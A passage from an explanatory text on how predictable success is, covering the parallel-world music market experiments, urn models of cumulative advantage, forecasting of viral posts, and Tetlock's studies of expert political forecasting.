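To find unfamiliar songs, the researchers drew bands at random from the paying members of a music website, then removed any that toured widely or had many page views. A student radio DJ and the music editor of the website where participants were recruited recognised none of the remaining bands.

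A song's success was its market share, meaning its share of all downloads in its world. The researchers measured inequality between songs with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have the same share and approaches 1 if one song has everything. They measured a song's unpredictability as the average gap between its market shares in two worlds:

uᵢ = average of |mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ| over all 28 pairs of worlds j and k

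Here mᵢⱼ is the market share of song i in world j. If a song had 2% of downloads in one world and 6% in another, that pair of worlds would contribute four percentage points. A song with the same share in every world would score zero.

Songs' shares would differ somewhat between two groups of 700 people by chance, even if nobody copied anyone. To measure this, the researchers split the independent visitors at random into two halves, compared the songs' shares in each half, and repeated this 1,000 times.

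### The fate of the best and worst songs

Visitors who could see the download counts tended to choose popular songs. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports the size of this effect in both experiments.

| | Experiment 1 (shuffled grid) | Experiment 2 (list sorted by popularity) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of playing the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
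| Chance of playing a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient, independent condition | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient, eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent condition, and every world in the second experiment was more unequal than any in the first. Salganik and Watts compare the difference in inequality between the experiments to the difference in income inequality between countries like France and countries like Nigeria.

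The songs' market shares also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent condition. Unpredictability was about 50% higher in the second experiment than in the first, but the increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A song's success depended partly on its quality, which Salganik and colleagues measured by its popularity in the independent condition. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The market shares of the best songs varied most from world to world, so their success was harder to predict than the failure of the worst songs.

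Salganik and Watts removed much of the luck by averaging each song's rank across all eight worlds, and the averages from the two experiments had a correlation of 0.93. A record company can't average out luck this way, because it releases a song into only one world.

### Reruns and failed forecasts

All eight worlds had the same songs, and random assignment gave them similar audiences, so neither the songs nor the audience's general tastes can explain why results differed between worlds. Even a forecaster who knew everything about both would have had to make the same forecast for a song in every world, and would have been wrong in any world where the result differed from that forecast.

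Salganik and colleagues could observe the same song in eight worlds, which let them separate chance from unrecorded facts about the song. No survey of individual lives allows this. The Fragile Families researchers, for example, could not observe two children who were alike in every respect.

Salganik and Watts also tested how much knowing people's tastes would help a forecaster. They used each song's market share in the independent condition to predict its share in a world where visitors saw the counts. In the second experiment, these predictions had only 16% less total error than giving every song an equal share.

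The true limit is probably higher than that. Copying made popular songs more popular, as the Gini coefficients show. The forecasts left this out, so they spread popularity too evenly across the songs. A forecaster who had seen earlier worlds could have corrected for this. The reduction was also 38% in a third experiment, whose 2,930 participants were older and each listened to about twice as many songs.

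Success with one audience barely helped to predict success with another. Using market shares in a world from the third experiment to predict shares in the second reduced the error by 2% compared with assuming equal shares, and predicting in the opposite direction slightly increased it. The acoustic ballad "Life's Mystery" finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds with younger audiences, but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds with older ones.

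### Cumulative advantage and the urn

Cumulative advantage is a process in which early popularity attracts further popularity. A standard model starts with one red ball and one blue ball in an urn. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of drawing red rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

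After two draws, the chance of two reds is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two blues is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. The same pattern holds for any number of draws, so after 100, every total from 0 to 100 reds is equally likely. As the drawing continues, the share of red balls settles toward a fixed value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Nobody could predict the final share of red by studying the balls, because the two colours don't differ in any way that affects the draws. The best forecast before the first draw is 0.5, with an R² of zero. If 70 of the first 100 draws are red, the urn then holds 71 red balls and 31 blue, and a forecaster who has watched the draws can predict a final red share of about 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

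In general, a forecaster who has watched n draws can predict the final share with an R² of n/(n + 2), which is 0.33 after one draw, 0.83 after ten and 0.98 after 100. Watching early results can therefore replace predicting in advance. A publisher in such a market would not benefit from better judges of manuscripts, but could print many books in small numbers and promote the ones that started to sell.

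### Markets that correct early errors

In the urn, the chance of drawing red always equals the current share of red, so an early lead has no tendency to shrink. People who also have their own tastes may behave differently. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that the better option will usually recover from a bad start.

He gives an example in which only 15% of people would choose option A over option B if they knew nothing about popularity, but 95% of the first people happen to choose A. If later people weigh their own preference and A's popularity equally, 55% of them will choose A, halfway between 15% and 95%. That is still a majority, but it lowers A's overall share, so the next people are less likely to choose A, and its share keeps falling. A's lead can last only if new people choose A at least as often as earlier people did.

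A forecaster who extrapolated from the first choices in this market would be badly wrong. Someone who had measured people's tastes would eventually be right, though it could take a long time. If A won 19 of the first 20 choices, its expected share would still be about 55% after 80 choices, 35% after 320 and 25% after 1,280.

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) created bad starts by reversing the true popularity ranking in an online music market with 12,207 participants, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Van de Rijt reanalysed this experiment and the original one. The displayed popularity influenced people's choices, but he found that the mismatch between quality and popularity had largely disappeared by the end and still seemed to be shrinking.

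Van de Rijt found the same tendency in Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. When the others were unanimous, participants repeated the wrong answer 37% of the time. When one other person answered correctly, the rate fell to 9%. He also ran a new experiment with longer sequences of choices, and the better option came to dominate in every trial.

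This weakens the case that luck has lasting effects in the music market. Salganik and colleagues had reported that inequality and unpredictability were fairly stable by the end of their experiments and would probably not have changed much with more visitors. But if a correction slows down as choices accumulate, as in the example above, it could easily look like stability over 700 visitors.

Van de Rijt's argument applies where people can easily find the less popular options. It doesn't cover shops with limited shelf space, or products that become more useful as more people own them. It only partly applies to the sorted list in the second music experiment, because people seldom played songs from the middle of the list. Visitors to the third experiment, which used the same layout, played more songs, and success seems to have been more predictable. Salganik and Watts suspect that the extra listening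 kept good songs from going unnoticed.

### Early success granted at random

Outside the laboratory, an early lead may be a sign of quality, so it is hard to tell whether the lead itself causes later success. Van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014), in *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, solved this problem by handing out early success at random on four websites. Healy (2014), in *Success breeds success up to a point*, reports their results:

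- On Kickstarter, where people raise money for projects, the researchers donated to 100 of 200 new projects. Of the projects they supported, 70% went on to attract another donor, compared with 39% of the rest.
- On Epinions, a review site, they rated a random selection of 305 new reviews "very helpful". Two weeks later, these had an average of 14.9 further positive ratings, compared with 11.4 for the others.
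- On Wikipedia, they gave an award to some of 521 highly productive editors, who then received more awards from other editors.
- On Change.org, they added a dozen signatures to 100 of 200 petitions. The effect was in the expected direction but weaker.

Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated the petition test with 400 petitions in *Success breeds success in collective political behavior*. This time the effect was statistically significant but small.

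Larger head starts added little further benefit. In another Kickstarter test, 32% of projects that received no donation from the researchers attracted a donor, compared with 74% of those given one donation and 87% of those given four. The difference between one donation and four was not significant, but it should have been much larger if each advantage had kept multiplying. The researchers concluded that cumulative advantage alone may not be able to produce the extreme inequality often attributed to it.

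An undeserved setback may also fade faster than an undeserved boost. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment with more than 100,000 comments on a news-sharing site. Starting a comment with a false upvote led to more upvotes, while starting it with a false downvote led to more downvotes but also enough upvotes to cancel them out.

### Party positions in parallel worlds

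In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (2019), Macy, Deri and colleagues applied the parallel-worlds design to politics. They asked 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with 20 statements on unfamiliar issues, such as banning cryptocurrencies. They had pretested the statements to find ones on which the parties did not already disagree much.

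Each of the two experiments had ten worlds. In eight of them, participants could see which party had so far been more likely to agree with each statement. In the other two, where they couldn't see this, the gap between the parties averaged about 10 percentage points. In the eight where they could, the gap was 29 points among people who identified strongly with their party and 21 points among the rest.

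Chance often determined which party took which side. On 13 of the 20 issues in Macy and colleagues' first experiment, Democrats were more favourable than Republicans in at least one world and less favourable in at least one other. Someone who saw only one of these worlds would probably have explained its divisions by the parties' values, but that explanation would have failed in a world where the parties had swapped sides.

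Macy and colleagues also tested whether early answers predict the later result, as early draws do in the urn. They predicted the gap between the parties on an issue in a given world from the answers of the first ten people in that world, and separately from the answers of people who had seen no party information. The table gives the correlation of each prediction with the later result.

| | First ten people in that world | People who saw no party information |
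|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (opinion survey) | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Experiment 2 (prediction game) | 0.42 | 0.69 |

In some places the paper gives 0.18 instead of 0.43. The lower figure is probably the share of variance explained, not a correlation, since 0.43 squared is about 0.18. Using it makes early observation look even better by comparison.

In the second experiment, participants competed for $100 by predicting which party would agree with each statement, but first they had to choose an explanation for the parties' views. This seems to have made them think more about the issue and copy less. Early answers were a worse predictor here than people's independent views. Whether a forecaster should study early results or underlying preferences therefore depends on how strongly people copy one another.

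Macy and colleagues found no sign that their worlds were converging, but they had designed the experiment to prevent convergence. Participants learned only which party was ahead on an issue, not by how much, so one dissenter rarely changed what the next person saw. In the music market, every download changed a song's download count. The researchers argue that their design is realistic because people usually know which party supports a policy without knowing the exact numbers. They accept that the worlds might have converged in a longer experiment.

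### Low stakes and unknown songs

Luck could easily affect the results in the music market. Downloads were free, and most visitors made little effort. The median visitor played one song and downloaded none. A typical song ended with only about 20 downloads in each world, so a few people could change its rank. Someone choosing a house or a surgeon has more reason to look past popularity.

The choice of songs may also have made quality look less important. The researchers excluded bands that were already doing well, which probably narrowed the range of quality, and luck can more easily outweigh small differences. Macy and colleagues likewise chose issues on which people had few fixed opinions. Their result suggests that chance can determine which positions the parties take on a new issue, but they don't claim that it explains long-standing disagreements, such as those over abortion.

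Salganik and colleagues, however, expect influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising, critics and the media all direct attention to certain products. Their participants also had only 48 songs to consider and could not discuss them. But real head starts are not always random. As National Geographic pointed out in its account of the Kickstarter study, people may give early support to projects that deserve it, so that small differences in quality gradually grow. Someone who could detect those differences early would then be better able to predict success.

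The experiments show that copying can make success depend on luck, but they can't measure how much of a real song's success is due to luck. Salganik and Watts call this an open question, since nobody can observe how the same song would have done if a real market had run again.

### What a better-informed predictor would need to know

Salganik and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that markets with social influence have inherent limits on prediction, "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". The worlds had the same songs and similar audiences, but not the same people arriving in the same order. A predictor who knew about those differences could have made a different forecast for each world.

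To predict the winner in one world before it opened, such a predictor would need to know:

- which 700 or so people would visit, in what order, and which world the computer would assign them to
- what each of them would think of each song, which is about 33,600 separate reactions
- how each person would respond to any set of download counts they might see
- the random order in which the grid showed the songs to each person, or the order of tied songs in the list

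Small prediction errors could matter a great deal, especially early on. In the second experiment, the first download moved a song to the top of the list, where the next visitor was much more likely to play it. Someone who predicted that download incorrectly would then have the songs in the wrong order for every later visitor.

The effects of some early accidents fade. In one world of the first experiment, the seventh visitor downloaded almost every song, which suddenly made the market far more equal. By the end, its inequality was about the same as in the other worlds. Someone who failed to foresee this visitor's behavior could still have correctly predicted the final level of inequality, though not necessarily which song would win.

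Much of this information did not exist when the market opened. The second experiment ran for 83 days, and many of its later visitors had probably not heard of the website when it began. Predicting their choices at that point would have required predicting what they would do, see and feel in the weeks before they visited. Some of that may have been fixed in advance and some may have been chance, and the experiment provides no way to separate the two. A forecaster who waited could have seen the first few dozen downloads on the website.

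## Predicting which posts will spread online

Social media companies have data that record companies lack: who shared a post, when, and often from whom that person got it. If missing data were the main reason hits are hard to predict, forecasts of popular posts should be much better than forecasts of popular songs.

Researchers usually define the size of a post's cascade as the number of times people share it. Most cascades are tiny and a few are enormous. In the Twitter data that Martin and colleagues used, posts averaged about two retweets, but fewer than 3% reached ten.

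With sizes this skewed, R² depends almost entirely on the largest cascades. Suppose that of 1,000 posts, 970 get one retweet, 29 get 30 and one gets 3,000. A forecaster who is exactly right about the 999 smaller posts but predicts the average (about five retweets) for the largest has an R² of 0.004. Another forecaster, who predicts five retweets for each of the 999 and 2,000 for the largest, has an R² of 0.89.

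### Forecasts made before a post appears

Martin and colleagues collected tweets from February 2015 that linked to 100 popular English-language websites. After they removed spam, they had 852 million tweets by about 51 million users. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last, so all the training tweets came before the ones the models had to predict. The most accurate model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

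They gave the model more information in stages:

| What the model used | R² |
|---|---|
| The link's website and subject, a spam score and the time of the tweet | Close to 0 |
| The same, plus average retweets of earlier tweets with the same link | Below 0.05 |
| The user's followers, activity and account age | Almost 0.2 |
| The same, plus the user's average retweets in the past | 0.42 |

The best score was 0.48, on 183 million tweets for which every feature was available. The identity of the user who posted a link mattered far more than the link's content. The user's past average alone predicted almost as well as all the features together.

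Martin and colleagues infer from this that much of the remaining variance is due to chance. They acknowledge that better features might be found, and the model lacked some obvious candidates. It had no data on how many people saw each tweet and little on content, since its only measure of a tweet's topic came from the words in the linked page's title. A link's past success could have made up for the limited data on content, because it reflects whatever people liked about the page, but the records ended in early January and so contained nothing about a news story that broke in February.

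### The ceiling in a simulated network

To find out how well a perfectly informed forecaster could do, Martin and colleagues simulated cascades:

1. They built a network of 7 million users, with numbers of followers distributed roughly as on Twitter.
2. They gave each post a level of appeal, defined as the average number of new people who share it because of each person who has shared it.
3. They chose a user to post it. Each sharer's contacts then shared it or not, independently and with a fixed probability, until a round produced no new sharers.
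4. They ran this 1,000 times for every combination of 10,000 starting users and 800 levels of appeal, which made 8 billion cascades.

Like the parallel music markets, the repeated runs show how much results vary when the starting conditions are the same. The maximum R² is 1 minus the ratio of the average variance among such runs to the variance among all cascades.

When all posts were equally appealing, the ceiling on predictive accuracy was 0.93 at the levels of appeal that best matched Twitter (0.2 to 0.3). It was probably this high because users differ enormously in how many followers they have, and the forecaster knew those numbers.

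The ceiling fell to 0.60 when appeal averaged 0.2 and varied by 15% between posts, even though the forecaster still knew each post's appeal exactly. This is surprising because knowing how posts differ should help a forecaster. Martin and colleagues say the likely reason is that more variation produces more posts with high appeal, and these posts have larger cascades that are more affected by chance.

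Real forecasters also have to estimate a post's appeal, and a small error in that estimate causes larger errors in the forecast as the post spreads. Suppose 1,000 people share a celebrity's post directly, and each sharer leads to *r* more on average. The second round has 1,000*r* sharers, the third has 1,000*r*², and the expected total over all rounds is 1,000/(1 − *r*) if *r* is below 1. If a forecaster overestimates *r* by 10%, the forecast is 10% too high for the second round, 21% for the third and 33% for the fourth.

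| Appeal (*r*) | Expected total | Standard deviation due to chance | Error from overestimating *r* by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,250 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 63 | 222 |
| 0.8 | 5,000 | 316 | 3,333 |

(The third column assumes that the number of new sharers follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events.)

For the most appealing post, the error from misjudging appeal is about ten times the typical error due to chance. R² is calculated from squared errors, so misjudging a few hits can lower it drastically. In the simulations by Martin and colleagues in which every post had an appeal of 0.3, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error in estimating appeal rose from 20% to 30%. A forecaster who knew that all the posts had the same appeal could have ignored the noisy estimates without losing accuracy, so the drop seems to apply only to a forecaster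 who treats the estimates as exact.

Martin and colleagues conclude that realistic limits are not far from the 0.48 they achieved, but their conclusion combines two kinds of uncertainty. In the simulation, variation between identical runs is aleatoric, while error in judging a post's appeal is epistemic, and a better judge could reduce it. The aleatoric part alone gives a ceiling anywhere from 0.93 to 0.60 or lower, depending on how much appeal varies, which nobody has measured on Twitter. Even this part is random only by assumption, because a real person's decision to share a post may depend on things that someone could know, such as whether they are online that evening.

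### Forecasts made after a cascade has begun

Cheng, Adamic and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014) by making predictions after a post had started to spread. The researchers, two of whom worked at Facebook, studied 150,572 public photos uploaded to the site in June 2013 and reshared at least five times. They used a model to predict, from information about the first five reshares, whether a photo would reach ten.

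They chose this target because about half the photos would reach it. The sizes of large cascades roughly followed a power law with an exponent α of about 2. Among cascades that reach size *k*, the share that also reach size *x* is then (*k*/*x*)^(α − 1), or about *k*/*x*. This share is one half when *x* = 2*k*, so a cascade of any size has about an even chance of doubling.

A simple logistic regression was right 79.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Features of the cascade's speed alone gave 78.0% accuracy, while features of the photo and its caption gave only 55.8%. Accuracy also improved as a cascade grew, so it was easier to predict whether a photo with 25 reshares would get another 25 than whether one with five would get another five.

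These results don't conflict with those of Martin and colleagues, who made their predictions before anyone had shared the post, whereas Cheng and colleagues already knew that five people had shared it and how quickly. As in the urn example, early results reveal much of what a forecaster couldn't have known beforehand. Hofman and colleagues call using them "peeking". It helps identify a popular post early, but it doesn't help an author decide what to write.

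The studies also tested different kinds of prediction. Under the power law, half the photos that reach ten reshares stop before 20, while one in 50 reaches 500. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict whether each photo with five reshares will reach ten and still have very little idea of the final sizes. Cheng and colleagues also left out photos with fewer than five reshares, so their model didn't have to identify the few posts that spread at all.

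Cheng and colleagues also compared how copies of the same photo spread when different people uploaded them. Typically, one or a few copies received most of the reshares. The Gini coefficient among copies of the same photo averaged 0.79, far higher than in any of the music markets. Yet when the researchers gave their model data on how ten copies began to spread, it picked the copy that ended up with the most reshares 49.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

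This is weaker evidence of luck than the music experiment, because the copies differed in who uploaded them and when. The most successful copy was twice as likely to be among the first fifth of uploads as among the last fifth. But it shows that results for the same content can vary widely and still be partly predictable once sharing begins.

### Different answers from the same data

Hofman and colleagues' model of Twitter cascades looked accurate on one measure and inaccurate on another. They used the same February 2015 tweets as Martin and colleagues and based their predictions only on each user's past success. They also varied whether the model predicted a cascade's size or just whether it would succeed, which unpopular posts they excluded, and how many retweets counted as success.

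The threshold for success has an especially large effect on measured accuracy. If success means at least ten retweets, predicting failure for every tweet in these data is right more than 97% of the time. With a threshold at the median, as in the Facebook study, the same strategy is right only half the time. Martin and colleagues point out that Jenders, Kasneci and Naumann, who had earlier claimed to predict viral tweets with "high accuracy", used a high threshold at which a naive baseline also did extremely well.

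Researchers can also choose whether to predict a cascade's size or its logarithm. Hofman and colleagues used logarithms, which make an error about a huge cascade count for much less. The choice reverses the ranking of the two forecasters from the start of this section:

| Forecaster | R² for size | R² for the logarithm of size |
|---|---|---|
| Right about every post except the largest | 0.004 | 0.89 |
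| Roughly right about the largest, and predicts the average for the rest | 0.89 | −5.5 |

An advertiser looking for a huge hit would prefer the second forecaster, while someone who wants to know how an ordinary post will do would prefer the first. Hofman and colleagues recommend that researchers report several measures and, when they make a firm claim, publicly register their choices in advance.

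### Language models and leaked information

Newer models can use the full text of a post, which might make up for the crude content features of 2015. But their test scores can overstate their accuracy if they use information from after the time of the forecast. This often happens when researchers split posts randomly into training and test data. A model may then learn from Friday's posts that a story was popular and use this to predict the success of Thursday's posts about it.

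Testing models on random splits of the data can inflate their scores, but doesn't always. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared random splits with splits by time for seven models that make predictions from the start of a cascade. Splitting by time raised every model's error on citations of physics papers, by 38% to 151%. But six of the seven models did slightly better with time splits on Twitter data, and results were mixed for the Chinese site Weibo. The switch also changed what the models had to predict, from growth after each item's own start to activity in the next calendar period, so the larger errors for citations may come partly from a harder task.

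Somvanshi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals*, used a small language model to turn the text of 788,873 Reddit posts into numbers, which they combined with the time of posting, the forum, and the topics that had recently surged on Wikipedia. They counted a post as viral if it was in roughly the top tenth of its forum and scored at least 100. Their model had an AUC of 0.84, but only 32% of the posts it predicted to go viral did so, and it missed 47% of the viral posts. The model was still useful for finding candidates, since the posts it picked were about three times as likely to go viral as the average post.

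Somvanshi and colleagues used Wikipedia data only from the days before each post, but they split the posts into training and test sets at random. They chose a random split because they wanted to know whether a post's fit with current events was related to its success, not to forecast future posts. The model could therefore learn from other posts about the same event, including later ones. It also learned each year's normal level of engagement from posts throughout that year, which a forecaster in January could not have done. Knowing these yearly levels accounted for most of the improvement over the model without dates or trends, and the Wikipedia topics added very little.

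Large language models pose a further problem because their training text may include a post or later discussion of it. In *Large Language Models Are Natural Video Popularity Predictors*, Kayal, Mettes and colleagues (2025) report 85.5% accuracy from combining a language model with another neural network. Such a score is evidence of predictive ability only if the videos are newer than the language model's training data, because otherwise the model might recognise a famous video from its description.

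Results for Reddit are less impressive. In *Reddit-V*, El-amrany, Brust and colleagues (2025) tested language models that had not been trained for the task, using only information available before anyone had reacted to a post. According to Somvanshi and colleagues, models trained specifically to predict virality did better in this test. The best model in *PoPreRo* (Rogoz, Nechita and Ionescu, 2024) reached only 61% accuracy on Romanian posts, and a small language model also did poorly. Because any leaked information would normally have raised the scores, these low scores are more informative than high ones would be. They are weaker evidence of what newer and much larger models could do.

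### The platform owner's advantage

Platforms' ranking systems help determine who sees each post, and therefore who can share it. If a ranking system shows one tweet to a million people and a similar tweet by the same user to a thousand, the difference in how far they spread looks like luck to an outside researcher, but the platform's owner can look up how many people were shown each tweet.

Cheng and colleagues had some of this inside information. They knew how many people had seen each photo, and the rate at which people viewed the original alone predicted doubling with 72% accuracy. Martin and colleagues had no such figures, so their R² of 0.48 is weak evidence of how well Twitter itself could have done.

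Platforms also change their ranking systems, which can make an outsider's model out of date, while the platform's owner would know about the change in advance. *Fractional physics-informed neural networks to model social media virality* (2026) models how posts grow on X (formerly Twitter), but predicts only the shape of the growth, not the final size. The paper warns that any change to X's ranking algorithm could alter the pattern, so its estimates hold only for the three months from November 2025 to January 2026.

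Even with inside information, a platform's owner can't be sure how people will react to a post before they see it. The Facebook study doesn't show how much that information would improve a forecast made before posting, because Cheng and colleagues counted views only after a photo had started to spread.

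## Forecasting tournaments among political experts

Political forecasts rely heavily on expert judgement because nobody can look up what governments, parties and armies are about to do. Experts seldom have to show how often they were right. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected and scored their predictions over about twenty years, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

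### Experts, chance and simple rules

Tetlock recruited 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* reports more than 82,000 predictions, while the Long Now Foundation (2007) reports 28,000 forecasts. These are probably two counts of the same data, since most questions had three possible outcomes and the experts gave a probability for each.

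One question, for example, might be whether a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts rated each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. Tetlock then scored the answers on calibration and on discrimination, which is how close the probabilities came to 1 for things that happened and 0 for things that didn't.

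*Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a summary of the book's results, lists the scores on a combined measure. "Foxes" and "hedgehogs" are two groups of experts who reasoned differently.

| Forecaster | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive distributed lag models | 0.07 |
| Extrapolating each case's recent past, cautiously | 0.035 |
| Extrapolating each case's recent past, aggressively | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
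| All experts | 0.00 |
| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |

The experts as a whole barely beat random guessing. They did much better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but specialists had trouble beating experts from other fields.

The best statistical models, which predict a variable from its own past values and those of related variables, explained an average of 47% of the variance in outcomes, while the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20%. If the analysts fitted the models only to data from before each forecast, the experts were far below the limit of what could be predicted, because information already available could have removed more than twice as much error as their forecasts did. Collins partly excuses the experts because they were filling in a survey with nothing at stake and probably answered many questions off the top of their heads.

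Access to classified information had no significant relationship with accuracy. The people who had access may have used the information badly, so this doesn't show that classified information is useless for forecasting. But a lack of it was probably not the main reason that most experts did poorly.

People often exaggerate how badly the experts did. The journalist Lehrer, for example, wrote that they often performed worse than chance. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) later scored the same project's forecasts of up to 25 years and rejected the claim that the experts were no better than dart-throwing chimps. Tetlock said in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that the major finding was how overconfident the experts were.

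### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock found that experts' political views, education and years of experience were poor predictors of their accuracy. Their style of reasoning was a better predictor. He distinguished two styles, hedgehog and fox, and borrowed the names from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the first chapter of the book, he describes hedgehogs as people who "know one big thing" and apply it everywhere, and foxes as people who know many small things, draw on several traditions and accept ambiguity.

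The gap between foxes and hedgehogs in the table is 0.04, four times the gap between experts and random guessing. Foxes still scored closer to hedgehogs than to the best models. The best foxes' forecasts explained about 20% of the variance in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs' forecasts explained less than 7%.

One reason may be that foxes learned more from their mistakes. Tetlock calculated how far each expert should have changed their mind after a surprise, given the probabilities they had stated beforehand. Foxes moved 59% of that distance and hedgehogs 19%. If the evidence should have lowered a forecast from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would have lowered it to about 62% and a typical hedgehog to about 74%.

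Hedgehogs also did worse in their own fields than outside them, so their knowledge seems to have made them more confident without making them more accurate. But hedgehogs with opposing theories were wrong in opposite directions, so averaging their forecasts could remove much of the error without any new facts. The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts.

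In one exercise, foxes were more prone than other experts to assign too much probability to detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, then had them give probabilities for many detailed ways it could stay together or split. Each expert's probabilities should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58 for all experts and 2.09 for foxes. After the foxes adjusted their numbers to add up to 1, their forecasts were only about as accurate as the hedgehogs'.

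### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock and his colleagues Barbara Mellers and Don Moore next studied how much forecasters could improve. Their Good Judgment Project entered a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. Its volunteers beat four other teams over four years and nearly 500 questions. One question asked whether Tunisia's president would go into exile within a month. AI systems have since attempted the same kinds of question.

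The project identified the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters. Tetlock and colleagues estimated that selecting superforecasters improved accuracy by 25–40% and that training improved it by 8–12%. If these are reductions in the Brier score, an ordinary forecaster who scored 0.20 would improve to about 0.18 with training, while a superforecaster would score between 0.12 and 0.15.

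The project also put forecasters into teams. According to the Long Now Foundation, much of the best forecasting came from teams that learned to collaborate well, and having diverse members helped. These teams may have had better forecasters to begin with, so their success alone doesn't show how much the teamwork added.

The project combined forecasts by giving extra weight to the people with the best records and then "extremising" the average, moving it further from 50%. Suppose two advisers who both started at 50% now say 70%. If they read the same report, the combined forecast should still be 70%. But if each has independent evidence, each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the combined odds are 49 to 9, or about 84%. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock says the adjustment should depend on how diverse the forecasters' viewpoints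 are.

Researchers measured the gains from training and selection by comparing people within one tournament, so easier questions can't explain them. At least some of the ordinary forecasters' errors were therefore epistemic and could be reduced. The results don't show how much of the experts' error in Tetlock's earlier study was reducible, because that study used different questions and time spans.

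### Bias, information and noise

A forecaster can improve by correcting a bias, finding better information or being more consistent. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) separate these three sources of improvement in *Bias, Information, Noise*, using data from the IARPA tournament. In their model, an event happens if a hidden quantity is above a threshold, and forecasters see imperfect signals of that quantity. Bias is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low overall. Information is the part of the signals that tracks the hidden quantity, and noise is the part that varies for unrelated reasons.

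A simpler version of the idea uses the Brier score directly. Let π be the probability that a forecaster's information really supports. If the forecaster adds a constant bias *b* and random noise with a standard deviation of *s*, and the noise is unrelated to anything else, then:

expected Brier score = variance of the outcome − variance of π + *b*² + *s*²

Suppose an event happens half the time, so the variance of the outcome is 0.25. The forecaster's information splits the cases evenly into those with a 30% chance and those with a 70% chance, so the variance of π is 0.04. The forecaster overestimates every probability by 10 points and adds noise of 20 points.

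| Forecaster | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0.25 |
| Has the information, with bias and noise | 0.26 |
| Same, without the noise | 0.22 |
| Same, without the noise or bias | 0.21 |
| Has better information (10% or 90%), without noise or bias | 0.09 |

The forecaster in the second row knows something useful but scores worse than someone who knows nothing. An expert who does no better than chance may therefore still have useful knowledge, because bias and noise can offset its benefit. Removing both would improve the forecaster's score only to 0.21, the best score possible with the existing information. Any further improvement requires better information.

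Satopää and colleagues found that training forecasters, putting them in teams and selecting talented ones all improved forecasts partly by reducing noise. This is encouraging for efforts to improve ordinary forecasters, but less so for efforts to get far beyond the best ones, because noise can't fall below zero.

### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

*Expert Political Judgment* found that forecasts were less accurate for more distant events, and that the rate of decline varied by region, period and type of outcome. But most of its forecasts covered five years or less. Longer forecasts are rare, and Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many older ones are too vague to score.

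Tetlock had asked some experts for longer-range forecasts in 1988 and 1997. In both years, they estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, they also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions secede. Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers in 2022.

They chose these subjects because both change slowly, which gave long-range forecasters a fair chance. This avoided questions that were hopelessly hard, such as who would be US president in 25 years, or too easy, such as whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb.

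| Outcome and time span | Share that changed | Brier score, always predicting that share | Brier score, non-experts | Brier score, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| New nuclear powers, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders and secession, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
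| Borders and secession, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders and secession, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

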